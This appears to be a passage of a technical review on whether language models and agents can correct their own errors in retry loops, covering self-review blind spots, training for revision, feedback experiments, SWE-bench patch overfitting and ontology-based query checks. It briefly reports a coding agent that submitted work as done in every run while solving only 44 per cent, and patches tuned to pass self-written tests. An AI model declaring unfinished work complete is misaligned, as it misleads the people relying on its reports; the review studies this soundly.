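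Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected. Li explains that a model asked to review its answer solves the problem again, and sometimes gets it right without ever recognising that the old answer was wrong. Solving the problem again can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, but Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen. It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for GPT-3.5, which could have detected 81.5 per cent of errors by calling most answers wrong.

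Each model wrote its own hint by naming the step it thought was wrong, then tried to fix that step. According to the abstract, hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight errors with hints and five without. The other two did worse with hints, probably because they often named the wrong step. Tyen and colleagues saw accuracy rise when the location was correct, so hint quality probably explains the difference.

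### The same mistake from another source

These results could mean that models lack the ability to see their mistakes, or that they have it and don't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to tell the two apart by placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. If the model corrects the user's error but leaves the identical one in its own reply, it did not lack the knowledge. Tsui measures the gap as a "blind spot":

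blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

When errors were inserted into GSM8K solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4 per cent of the time if the error was presented as the user's and 65.5 per cent if it was presented as the model's own. This relative drop in accuracy, about 33 per cent, is called the blind spot. It averaged 64.5 per cent over three sets of problems for 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer.

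Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. On the GSM8K problems, the average accuracy of the 14 models rose from 18.3 to 79.6 per cent, close to the 88.1 per cent they reached when the error came from the user. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary collections of example conversations contain almost no passages in which a writer notices and corrects a mistake, while text produced by reasoning models contains many. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76 per cent. Nearly all of these examples were about subjects other than mathematics, so the model probably learned to re-examine its work rather than gaining new mathematical knowledge.

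Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar effect in agents. They inserted a wrong claim into an agent's private reasoning and kept the cases where the agent did not correct it as it continued. They then asked the agent to audit its work, either with the claim only in its own reasoning or with an exact copy presented as a user's message, a tool's result or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one relabelled version led the agent to reject the claim significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

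Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected the claim in 16.7 per cent of arithmetic cases when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 70 per cent when it also appeared as a stored memory. Repeating the claim within the reasoning added only 6.7 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect. When the agent was warned that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, the rejection rate fell to 3.3 per cent.

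The important limitation for retry loops is that Chen and colleagues credited an agent only when it explicitly said the claim was wrong. Many agents ignored the claim and reached the right answer without comment, and relabelling did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers. Each result also comes from only about 30 cases, selected because the agent had failed. The researchers already knew which claim to relabel, but a deployed system would first have to find it, which was the hard part in Tyen and colleagues' tests.

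Neither study shows how often the same treatment would make a model reject a correct answer, because the inserted claims were always wrong. Most answers from a deployed agent are usually right, and "Wait" might lead the model to abandon them, as the challenges did in the FlipFlop experiment. Relabelling can also increase errors. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim in 3.3 per cent of cases, but in 70 per cent when it was told to treat the stored memory as true without checking it. A clinical agent told to trust values from an earlier extraction could repeat their errors in the same way.

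### Training a model to revise

If the habit of checking comes from training, better training should improve it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models to correct their own answers with a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for good ones. SCoRe has the model answer each problem, then asks it to correct any error and answer again.

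Rewarding correct answers alone did not teach the model to revise, because it could earn the same reward by improving its first answer and then leaving it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages. In the first stage, they trained it to improve its second answer while keeping its first answer close to the original model's. In the second stage, they rewarded both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

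They trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash this way and tested it on 500 problems from MATH. The table's two right-hand columns show their figures converted into shares of the wrong and correct first answers.

| Model | First answer correct | After review | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

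After training, reviewing its own answer raised the model's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2. The model mostly learned when to leave its answer alone. Of the 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

Part of the final accuracy also came from better first answers. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues trained the model only to answer once, and it got 61.8 per cent of the problems right. Training it to revise therefore added 2.6 points, or 13 problems out of 500. The benefit was larger on programming. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of tasks and tested it on HumanEval, where a review raised accuracy from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent, mainly because the model corrected more of its wrong answers. Before this training, a review had raised accuracy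 from 53.7 to 56.7 per cent.

SCoRe needs known correct answers during training but no oracle when the model is in use. In clinical extraction, those answers would have to come from records that experts have already labelled. Kumar and colleagues also trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites two methods from 2025, S²R and ReVISE, that continue this line by also training models to verify their own answers.

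### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and their developers often train them by rewarding correct results. Much of their self-correction happens during that reasoning, before any retry loop runs. Tsui found little or no blind spot in them. When Chen and colleagues inserted wrong claims into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, it rejected them in every condition, although the test was small. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too sweeping for current models, at least for arithmetic and logic.

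In Liu and Meng's tests, a further review after the final answer helped o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered accuracy for GPT-5. A model that checks its work before answering has already removed the errors it can recognise, so those left in its answer are mostly ones that a similar check missed. Another review without new information can then do little except change correct answers.

### When the model lacks the knowledge

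The argument that self-correction fails because of prompting or training, rather than a lack of ability, is convincing for the errors that Tsui and Chen et al. inserted, but less so for errors models make themselves. Tsui also collected wrong answers from three small models and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them, depending on the model and question type.

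One of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, had corrected 65.2 per cent of the errors inserted into GSM8K solutions when they appeared as the user's. It corrected only 9.9 per cent of its own errors from a harder collection of mathematics problems, and 12.4 per cent after Tsui left out the olympiad-level sets. Tsui treats the two lower figures as the minimum share of its own errors that the model had the knowledge to catch. It may have missed the rest because it lacked the knowledge or for some other reason, and the experiment cannot separate the two. But the low figures suggest that presenting an answer as someone else's will not expose most of a small model's own errors. If an agent is right 80 per cent of the time and repairs 10 per cent of its errors, a review raises its accuracy only if the agent changes fewer than 2.5 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones.

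Arithmetic and logic tasks favour intrinsic self-correction, because the model knows the rules and the question contains everything it needs. If models fail to correct themselves on these tasks, that is a reason to expect failure in harder fields, but success carries over only to errors where the model has the relevant knowledge and didn't apply it. An agent that knows how pathologists calculate core involvement but copied the wrong number may well correct itself after being prompted with "Wait", or when the number is presented as another program's output.

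Some domain errors depend on facts that are in neither the model nor the prompt. Suppose a research project counts healthy tissue from a cancer patient as a case because the patient has the disease, but the agent labels the sample as a control. Both labels are reasonable, and only the project's definitions decide between them. An agent that has never seen those definitions will have no reason to change its answer, however many times it reviews the sample. If it changes the label because a prompt expressed doubt, the new label may be correct, but the agent would be just as likely to change the labels of true controls.

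## Experiments and trace studies in which the agent receives feedback

Feedback can supply facts that a model lacks, but it helps only if it covers the error and the model uses it to make the correct change. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately. Some give models feedback that is correct by design and measure how many errors remain. Others examine the feedback that working agents get, usually test results, and count the wrong answers that pass.

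### Feedback that lists every fault

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses writing tasks that a short program can check completely. Exact-length tasks require a set number of words and certain phrases. Lexical tasks require particular words, sometimes at fixed positions. Compositional tasks combine a required number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation. If a text was too long, for example, it gave the current count, the target and the number of words to delete. The model could revise up to eight times, and the same program decided whether it had succeeded, so there were no grading errors.

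They ran 19 models on 480 cases of each kind. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of cases that met every constraint in the end.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
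| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

These figures include first drafts that were already correct, so a model could score well by writing better drafts. To rule this out, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave different models the same drafts for 240 exact-length cases. Starting from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6 per cent of cases and Qwen3 14B itself in 15.8 per cent, so the gap arose during revision.

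Some models barely responded to the report. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from a 10-word cut to a 20-word addition. Others repeated drafts. In 84.8 per cent of the failed exact-length runs, the model returned a draft identical to an earlier one, and more than half of the failed runs ended with the same draft three times in a row.

When two small models began to repeat themselves, Jiang, Liu and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation, keeping only the current draft and its report. The rate at which the models stopped repeating themselves at the next step rose by 42 and 49 percentage points. Final success rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points, to 21.7 and 8.3 per cent, because most of the new drafts were wrong in a different way.

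The two strongest models failed in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer, so acting on a complete report is hardly a limit for them on tasks like these. But the reports contained the whole remedy, and a fix such as deleting twelve words requires no subject knowledge. For most clinical variables, nobody could write a program that produces such complete reports, because the program would need the right answer for every record.

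### Feedback that explains the mistake

On harder problems, the model has more left to do after reading the feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nine sets of questions, including competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, for some sets, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer in the explanation. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds. Because this oracle feedback was given only after wrong answers, accuracy could not fall.

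Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then flattened. After ten rounds, even the best models fell short of the accuracy they would have reached by using all the valid feedback, by 15 to 25 percentage points on AIME and 3 to 8 points on GPQA. The content of the feedback made a large difference. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 per cent on AIME when given explanations, but only about 47 per cent when told only that its answer was wrong.

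On the multiple-choice sets, the models could have found the right option by elimination, but they often chose the same one or two options again. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues drew 25 answers at a time and discarded those already rejected, accuracy improved but remained below the target.

They then had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 never fixed. Depending on the version and question set, it classified 62.8 to 100 per cent as "feedback resistance", meaning that the model did not incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 per cent of the labels they checked. On MMLU Pro, a set of questions from many subjects, another 28 to 31 per cent of these unfixed errors came from poor feedback, even though the feedback's writer had the correct answer.

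Despite its name, the "resistance" category probably includes cases where the models were unable to apply the feedback as well as cases where they rejected it. No model scored above 20 per cent on a set of problems that required multiplication under unfamiliar rules. Neither the model's confidence nor its likely familiarity with the topic explained which errors persisted. Different models kept failing on different questions, so passing a failed question to a second model might help, though Jiang, Zhang and colleagues did not report testing this.

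These experiments show which errors remain after feedback, but measuring how much feedback helps requires having the model revise the same answer without it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes this comparison on 1,000 naturalistic examples of flawed answers. A large model resolved the issue in 70 per cent of cases without feedback and 89 per cent with it. For a small model, the figures were 26 and 53 per cent. The score measures only whether the revision resolved the issue, not whether it also damaged correct parts of the answer.

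### Feedback on broken rules

A program can check many of the rules that agents must follow when they use tools. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 tasks with an average of seven kinds of constraint each. A task might limit the number of tool calls, require authorisation before the agent reads certain data, or specify what the final answer must contain. Code checks every step, and if the agent breaks a rule, the code returns a detailed message and prompts the agent to revise.

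Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36 per cent of its violations, the highest rate among nine models, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.57 per cent, the lowest. Correction rates were relatively high for the errors that schema validation catches, namely calls to nonexistent tools, missing parameters and values of the wrong type. Models did worse on rules about the order of tool calls and the content of the final answer, even though the feedback messages covered those rules too.

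With its reasoning mode on, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8 per cent of the tasks without breaking any rule and 34.2 per cent when corrected violations were allowed, so more than half of its successes included a correction. GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules but corrected less, and its corresponding figures were 18.2 and 24.5 per cent.

Some failures have causes other than misunderstanding the message. An agent that exceeds the limit on rounds cannot revise, because the task ends. In other cases, the repair introduced a new error. Ye and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, when reasoning at length, sometimes changed correct parameter values while fixing another error.

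### How tests enter a program-repair loop

In all these experiments, somebody made sure that the feedback covered the error. In program repair, by contrast, the agent has to work with whatever checks are available. SWE-bench, the most widely used benchmark in this field, consists of real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code and writes a patch. The benchmark then scores the patch with hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

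The project's existing tests rarely exercise the behaviour the issue describes, so they are of limited use to the agent. Many agents therefore write a new test from the issue and revise the patch until it passes. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied such a loop on 449 issues. The loop runs the generated test on the old code, where it should fail, and on the patched code, where it should pass. If either result is wrong, a model reads the logs and changes the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds.

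One issue came from Django, a framework for building websites. A page displayed stored data in Python's notation, with single quotes, when it should have used JSON, a standard text format with double quotes. The first patch failed the generated test, which checked one simple value, and the revised patch passed. But for data that JSON cannot represent, the revised patch displayed an empty value, while the developers' hidden test required Python's notation. The loop's only test for this issue contained no such data, so nothing triggered another revision.

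| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the generated test at once | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that passed only after the loop | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |

The formal models predicted that answers accepted after a retry would be wrong more often than those accepted at once. Here they were wrong about three times as often for Claude and nearly twice as often for GPT-4o, though each figure is based on only 22 patches. The loop also produced a net gain of only five correct patches from the 220 of Claude's that had failed the generated test. Eight ended up passing both the generated and the hidden tests, but one of those had been correct from the start, and the loop broke two other correct patches.

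Because the same model wrote the patch and the test, a misreading of the issue could affect both. The problem remained when Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from Claude and revealed only whether the patch had passed. Of the 18 patches the loop repaired, 13 were wrong.

They also measured how well the loop would work with the developers' own tests for the issue. Of the patches that passed those tests, 5.8 per cent of Claude's and 11.3 per cent of GPT-4o's still broke something else in the project, so even a reliable test of the requested change can miss damage elsewhere.

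### What the loop may see

That last experiment sets an upper limit, because developers seldom have such tests before somebody has fixed the bug. To predict how a loop will perform in use, an experiment must give it only the signals that a deployed agent would have, and score it on separate evidence. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) center their audit of 33 studies, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, on this distinction. They argue that once an agent has used a test result to revise a patch, that test no longer counts as unseen validation. The test can still detect later damage, but the patch passes it partly because the agent used its result to revise the patch.

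The agent's own decision that it has finished is always available in deployment, but it can be worthless as a check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44 per cent of them. A loop that retried only when this model submitted nothing would have caught none of its wrong submissions.

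### How many accepted patches are wrong

The benchmark's hidden tests can miss errors too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines 877 patches from three systems. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-reviewed tasks. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests, and running all of them exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8 per cent.

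A tool called PatchDiff then generated inputs on which 260 patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. A difference does not prove an error, because an issue may allow more than one behaviour. Manual inspection of 77 of these patches found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and left 51 undecided. Half of the wrong patches had passed every developer test.

From this sample, the study estimates that 11.0 per cent of all accepted patches were wrong. This estimate counts the undecided patches as correct, so the true share could be higher. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31 per cent.

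Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests instead. They had a language model write tests for relevant lines that the existing tests did not run. They then had it write subtly wrong patches that passed, and more tests to reject those patches. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 per cent) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

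In one rejected group, 25 patches passed a database password to another program without first converting it to text. The patched code would fail if the password were a number, but the original test used only a text password, so it did not catch this. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. However, the issue asked for a change in how the code starts the other program, and reviewers might reasonably disagree about whether it also required support for numeric passwords.

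The figure of one in five depends on the new tests being right. Wu and colleagues report that an early version of the tests included some tied to details of the developers' fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and that the team revised or removed these before the main evaluation. Some unfair tests may remain, and some wrong patches may still pass. Human judgement doesn't fully settle which patches are correct either. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues describe, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 62.4 per cent of them.

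### Tests that reject correct patches

SWT-Bench, which introduces a benchmark for generated tests, also uses such tests to filter patches. Of the patches the filter kept, 47.8 per cent were correct by the benchmark's standard, but it kept only 20 per cent of the correct patches, a false-alarm rate of 80 per cent. A retry loop with this filter would therefore send most correct patches back for revision.

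SWEPatchTest, another benchmark that Wu and colleagues audited, requires tests both to accept correct patches and to reject wrong ones. In the best setup, the generated tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix in 59.3 per cent of tasks. They also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one in only 9.2 per cent. This second requirement becomes harder to meet as more patches are sampled, so 9.2 per cent is not a general measure of test quality. But the gap shows that a test can give the right result on the old code and the developers' fix and still wrongly accept or reject other patches.

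A good test can still produce a wrong verdict if the software around it fails. An audit called UTBoost corrected the program that reads the test logs, and that correction alone changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified. A retry loop that relied on the faulty verdicts would have retried correct patches or stopped on incorrect ones.

### Agents that recover during a task

Agents recover from many errors when they can see the consequences. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,259 recorded runs of agents that browsed the web, edited documents and spreadsheets, and worked across several applications. After each action, the agents received a screenshot, page content or a message from the application, and then chose what to do next. No separate check rejected their work.

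On desktop tasks, the agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8 per cent), with a median of two steps between the error and the recovery. On web tasks they recovered from 66 of 201 (32.8 per cent), with a median of three. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4 per cent of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8 per cent.

The difference between desktop and web tasks is harder to interpret because a different model, GPT-5, did the web tasks. The web records also contained no original screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries.

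In one web task, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later. The feedback worked because the screen after the error did not look as the agent expected. In other cases, agents that had been switching between the same pages stopped without mentioning a mistake. Of the 725 recoveries, 172 had no identifiable moment when the agent recognised the error.

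The main results are broken down by model and task set, not by kind of error, so they do not show whether agents recover from navigation errors more often than from content errors. Familiarity with a type of error may help. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type in that run, but from only 47.5 per cent of later errors of a different type. However, some types may be easier to recover from, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

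Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently read each run and marked the errors. Three researchers who study LLM agents then checked every marked error and re-examined the whole run if the two models disagreed. They recorded a recovery only if there was visible evidence that the agent had removed the error or the obstacle it caused.

Suppose an agent in such a study copies "6", a length, from a biopsy note into a spreadsheet column for percentage involvement. The screen shows the number the agent meant to enter, so nothing prompts a correction. The study's dataset would include the error only if one of the annotating models or a reviewer knew that the 6 was a length. If both models missed it, the procedure would give the reviewers no particular reason to look for it.

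The recovery rates therefore describe errors that the annotators noticed. They were less likely to notice errors with no visible consequence, and agents would probably recover from those less often. If the annotators had missed 300 such errors on the desktop tasks and the agents had recovered from none, the true rate would be 43.9 per cent instead of 54.8.

Duan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, at the time of an error, whether the agent would recover without help. For the three desktop agents, it identified 59 to 75 per cent of the errors they did not recover from. This could help a developer decide when to interrupt an agent, but only after something else has detected the error, because the classifier was given the step where the error occurred.

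Recovering from every annotated error did not guarantee a correct result. Agents completed 60.0 per cent of tasks when they recovered from all annotated errors, 18.0 per cent when they recovered from only some, and 20.6 per cent when they recovered from none. Some of the agents that failed despite recovering from all annotated errors may have run out of steps or been unable to finish the task, and others may have made errors that were not annotated. The completion rates alone do not show which of these explanations is correct.

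## An experiment on the check itself: ontology rules applied to database queries

Most experiments on retry loops take the check as given and study how the agent responds to its messages. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) studied the check itself. They ran several checks on the same answers and counted how many wrong answers each check caught, how many correct answers it flagged, and how many of each changed after a retry.

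The agents in this experiment answered questions from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as three-part statements, such as "Dublin, is a, city". To answer a question, the agent writes a query, which is a pattern with blanks, such as "Dublin, population, ?", and the database returns whatever fills the blanks. An ontology describes, in machine-readable form, what kinds of things a graph contains and how they relate. For example, it may specify that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person. A program can turn such statements into rules and flag any query that breaks one.

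Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with an invented ontology that covers birth dates and birthplaces but omits "population", a property that appears in the data.

| Question | What the agent's query asks for | Result of the rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | flag, because a city cannot have a birth date | wrong answer caught |
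| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | flag, because the ontology does not declare "population" | false alarm |
| Who founded Dublin? | people born in Dublin | pass, because every type fits | wrong answer missed |

The birth-date query also returns nothing, so running it would have exposed the error. The query for people born in Dublin returns a list of names that looks like an answer. It passes the rules because they check the query against the ontology and the data, but not against the question.

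### How the study worked

The main graph was part of UniProt, a public database of proteins. Orzechowski and colleagues compared ontologies from three sources. The curated ontology was UniProt's own, as published. A program built the data-derived ontology by summarizing which kinds of things each property connects in the data and allowing every combination that occurs at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the LLM-generated ontologies from the same summary and a sample of records. For some of them, the summary had masked names, which made it harder for the model to recall UniProt's published ontology. The same software turned all the ontologies into rules.

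A program generated 210 test questions from seven templates and paired each with a query whose result served as the correct answer. Seven models answered every question three times, with no ontology in the prompt. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the rules could check, and 15.5 per cent of these answers were wrong.

A flag triggered one retry. The agent was told that its earlier answer had been set aside, and it could query the database again before giving a final answer. In one version, the message named the broken rule and the part of the query that broke it. In the other, the message was only "Please re-check your answer."

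Because the agents made few errors, the researchers also planted faults in correct queries. They invented identifiers, swapped an item for one of another type, or changed the meaning of the query, such as by asking for the maximum instead of the minimum. This gave 9,753 queries with a changed answer, alongside 3,630 correct ones. The baseline, which needs no ontology, was a loop that retries only when a query returns nothing.

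Before running any test question, the researchers registered their main claims, the statistical tests and the smallest differences they would treat as important. For the registered comparisons, they tested the ontologies as checks on the planted faults and correct queries. The results on agents' real answers are exploratory.

### Flags on real answers

The table shows how the checks performed on the agents' own answers. The last two columns count answers that changed after one retry. The LLM judge was the agent's own model, which read the question, query, results and answer.

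| Check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags on wrong answers | Fixed | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% | 2 | 0 |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 28 | 5 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% | 3 | 1 |
| Curated and data-derived together | 19.5% | 17.8% | 16.7% | 30 | 5 |
| LLM judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% | 40 | 83 |

Since 15.5 per cent of the checked answers were wrong, random flags would fall on wrong answers 15.5 per cent of the time. The curated ontology's flags did so 17.1 per cent of the time, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval −2.3 to 6.3). The abstract calls these flags "only marginally more precise than random flags", and because the interval includes zero, they may have been no better. By the formula for accepted answers, about 84.8 per cent of the answers that passed the check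 were correct, compared with 84.5 per cent of all checked answers.

The data-derived ontology's flags were right more often, but it missed over 90% of wrong answers. Adding its rules to the curated ones caught three more wrong answers and raised 28 more false alarms.

### What the retries changed

The rates imply that the curated ontology flagged about 99 wrong answers and 480 correct ones. Retries fixed 28 of the wrong answers and made five of the correct ones wrong, a net gain of 23 correct answers out of 3,383. The median retry used about 66,000 tokens and took 46 seconds.

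The loop gained accuracy even though its flags were hardly better than random, because the agents kept 99 per cent of the correct answers that it flagged. Retrying the same number of randomly chosen answers might have worked about as well, though the study did not test this. The results for the generic message support that reading, since it fixed about 20 answers and corrupted about one without describing the supposed error. In the registered comparison, which weights the models equally, the specific message changed accuracy by 0.2 points per flagged answer, with an interval from −3.2 to 3.1, so a small benefit or a small harm remains possible.

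Retries prompted by the LLM judge, by contrast, did more harm than good, corrupting 83 answers and fixing 40, even though the judge caught twice as many wrong answers as the curated ontology at a similar false-alarm rate. When the judge flagged a correct answer, the agents changed it to a wrong one about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the curated ontology. The retry message included the judge's reason, and a model may be more likely to change its answer when given a plausible argument against it than when told that it broke a rule.

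The corruption rate also varied between ontologies. When the flags came from an ontology that Claude had written with the original names visible, agents corrupted 24.2 per cent of the correct answers it flagged. The models and their first answers were the same, so the difference probably comes from which answers that ontology flagged or from the messages it produced. A corruption rate measured with one check may therefore not apply to another.

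Similar experiments with SQL, the standard language for querying tabular databases, show that false alarms can be much worse. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured their effect on 1,534 questions from the BIRD benchmark. One self-correction prompt flagged 205 of GPT-4o's wrong queries and fixed 162 of them (79 per cent). Its precision implies that it also flagged about 126 correct queries. Accuracy rose by only 2.34 points, or 36 queries, so the prompt must have broken nearly all 126. The same prompt lowered a stronger system's accuracy from 71.4 to 61.3 per cent.

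The UniProt agents may have kept more of their correct answers because they could query the database again and because the message they received did not specify what to change. They were also newer models. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

Hong and colleagues trained a separate model to check SQL queries for errors before the loop tried to repair them. It caught 76 per cent of GPT-4o's wrong queries, and 80 per cent of the queries it flagged were in fact wrong. With this detector, the loop raised accuracy from 55.9 to 66.2 per cent, but on the stronger system only from 71.4 to 72.3 per cent.

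### Planted faults make checks look better

Running the query exposed 79.2 per cent of the planted faults, because most of the faulty queries returned nothing. It exposed only 2.5 per cent of the agents' own errors. The curated ontology caught 60.1 per cent of the planted faults and 18.9 per cent of the agents' own errors. The LLM judge caught about 98 per cent of the planted faults and about 40 per cent of the agents' own errors. A developer who tested a check only on planted faults would greatly overestimate what it catches in use.

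The registered comparison of false alarms avoids this problem because it uses correct queries. The curated ontology's false-alarm rate was 8.6 points higher than the data-derived ontology's (interval 6.0 to 11.2) and 15.7 points higher than the average for the ontologies that Claude wrote from masked names (interval 13.7 to 17.9). Both differences exceeded the registered margin of five points. The data-derived ontology has an advantage here because it cannot reject a combination that occurs at least five times in the same data.

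The curated ontology also caught fewer of the planted type swaps, by 22.3 points. This result is less informative because the researchers made the swaps from the same list of combinations that defines the data-derived ontology. For swaps between closely related items, the difference was only 1.3 points, and its interval included zero.

The LLM-generated ontologies varied a lot. One that Claude wrote with the original names visible caught 43.4 per cent of the real errors but flagged 24.3 per cent of the correct answers, while Claude's other two each caught less than 9 per cent of the errors. Two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote ontologies that flagged about 60 per cent of correct queries on average.

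### Why the rules flagged correct answers

To find the source of the false alarms, Orzechowski and colleagues added the curated ontology's rules one group at a time. With only the rules about what kind of thing an item is, the check caught 3.1 per cent of wrong answers and flagged 0.6 per cent of correct ones. Adding rules about which kinds of things a property may connect raised the figures to 8.0 and 8.8 per cent. Also requiring the ontology to declare every term in the query raised them to 18.9 and 16.8 per cent.

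Flags from the rules about connections were no more precise than random flags. Flags from the other two groups of rules were 8.0 points more precise than random (interval 1.8 to 15.3). A developer might therefore do better by dropping the rules about connections, but this analysis was exploratory and would need to be confirmed on new questions.

Two annotators also examined 32 false alarms from four public graphs, without knowing which model had answered. All 32 answers were correct. The annotators agreed on the cause in 28 cases. In 17, the query used a term that the ontology did not declare, as in the population example.

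The other 11 came from treating the ontology's statements as requirements, which its language was not designed for. In that language, the statement that only people have birth dates lets a program infer that anything with a birth date is a person. The check instead requires the database to label it as a person, so it flags a correct query about someone's birth date if that label is missing.

Some published ontologies also do not match their own data. UniProt's ontology declares that the values of one property are floating-point numbers, but all 139 values are integers. Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, has four undeclared properties that each occur at least 15,000 times in its data. A program can find such mismatches by comparing an ontology with its data before anyone uses the ontology to check an agent.

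### Valid queries that answer another question

The rules caught few of the planted faults that kept every type correct. The table gives catch rates by kind of fault. The last column shows the catch rate expected from random flags as frequent as the curated ontology's.

| Planted fault | Query returned nothing | Curated | Data-derived | LLM-generated, masked names | Random flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
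| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 48.1% |
| Item of another type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
| Constant of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Change of meaning | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.9% |

A query for the maximum instead of the minimum breaks no rule, because both are valid operations on the same values. The biopsy value "percent involved: 6" passed its schema for the same reason. The LLM judge caught all 41 changes of meaning it examined, but it could compare them with the question.

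The annotators also examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, and agreed on the kind of error in 41. In 21 of those 41, the query followed the wrong path through the graph, as in the question about Dublin's founder. In another 13, it used the wrong filter or scope. The annotators judged that rules of this kind could have caught almost none of the missed errors, even with a correct ontology.

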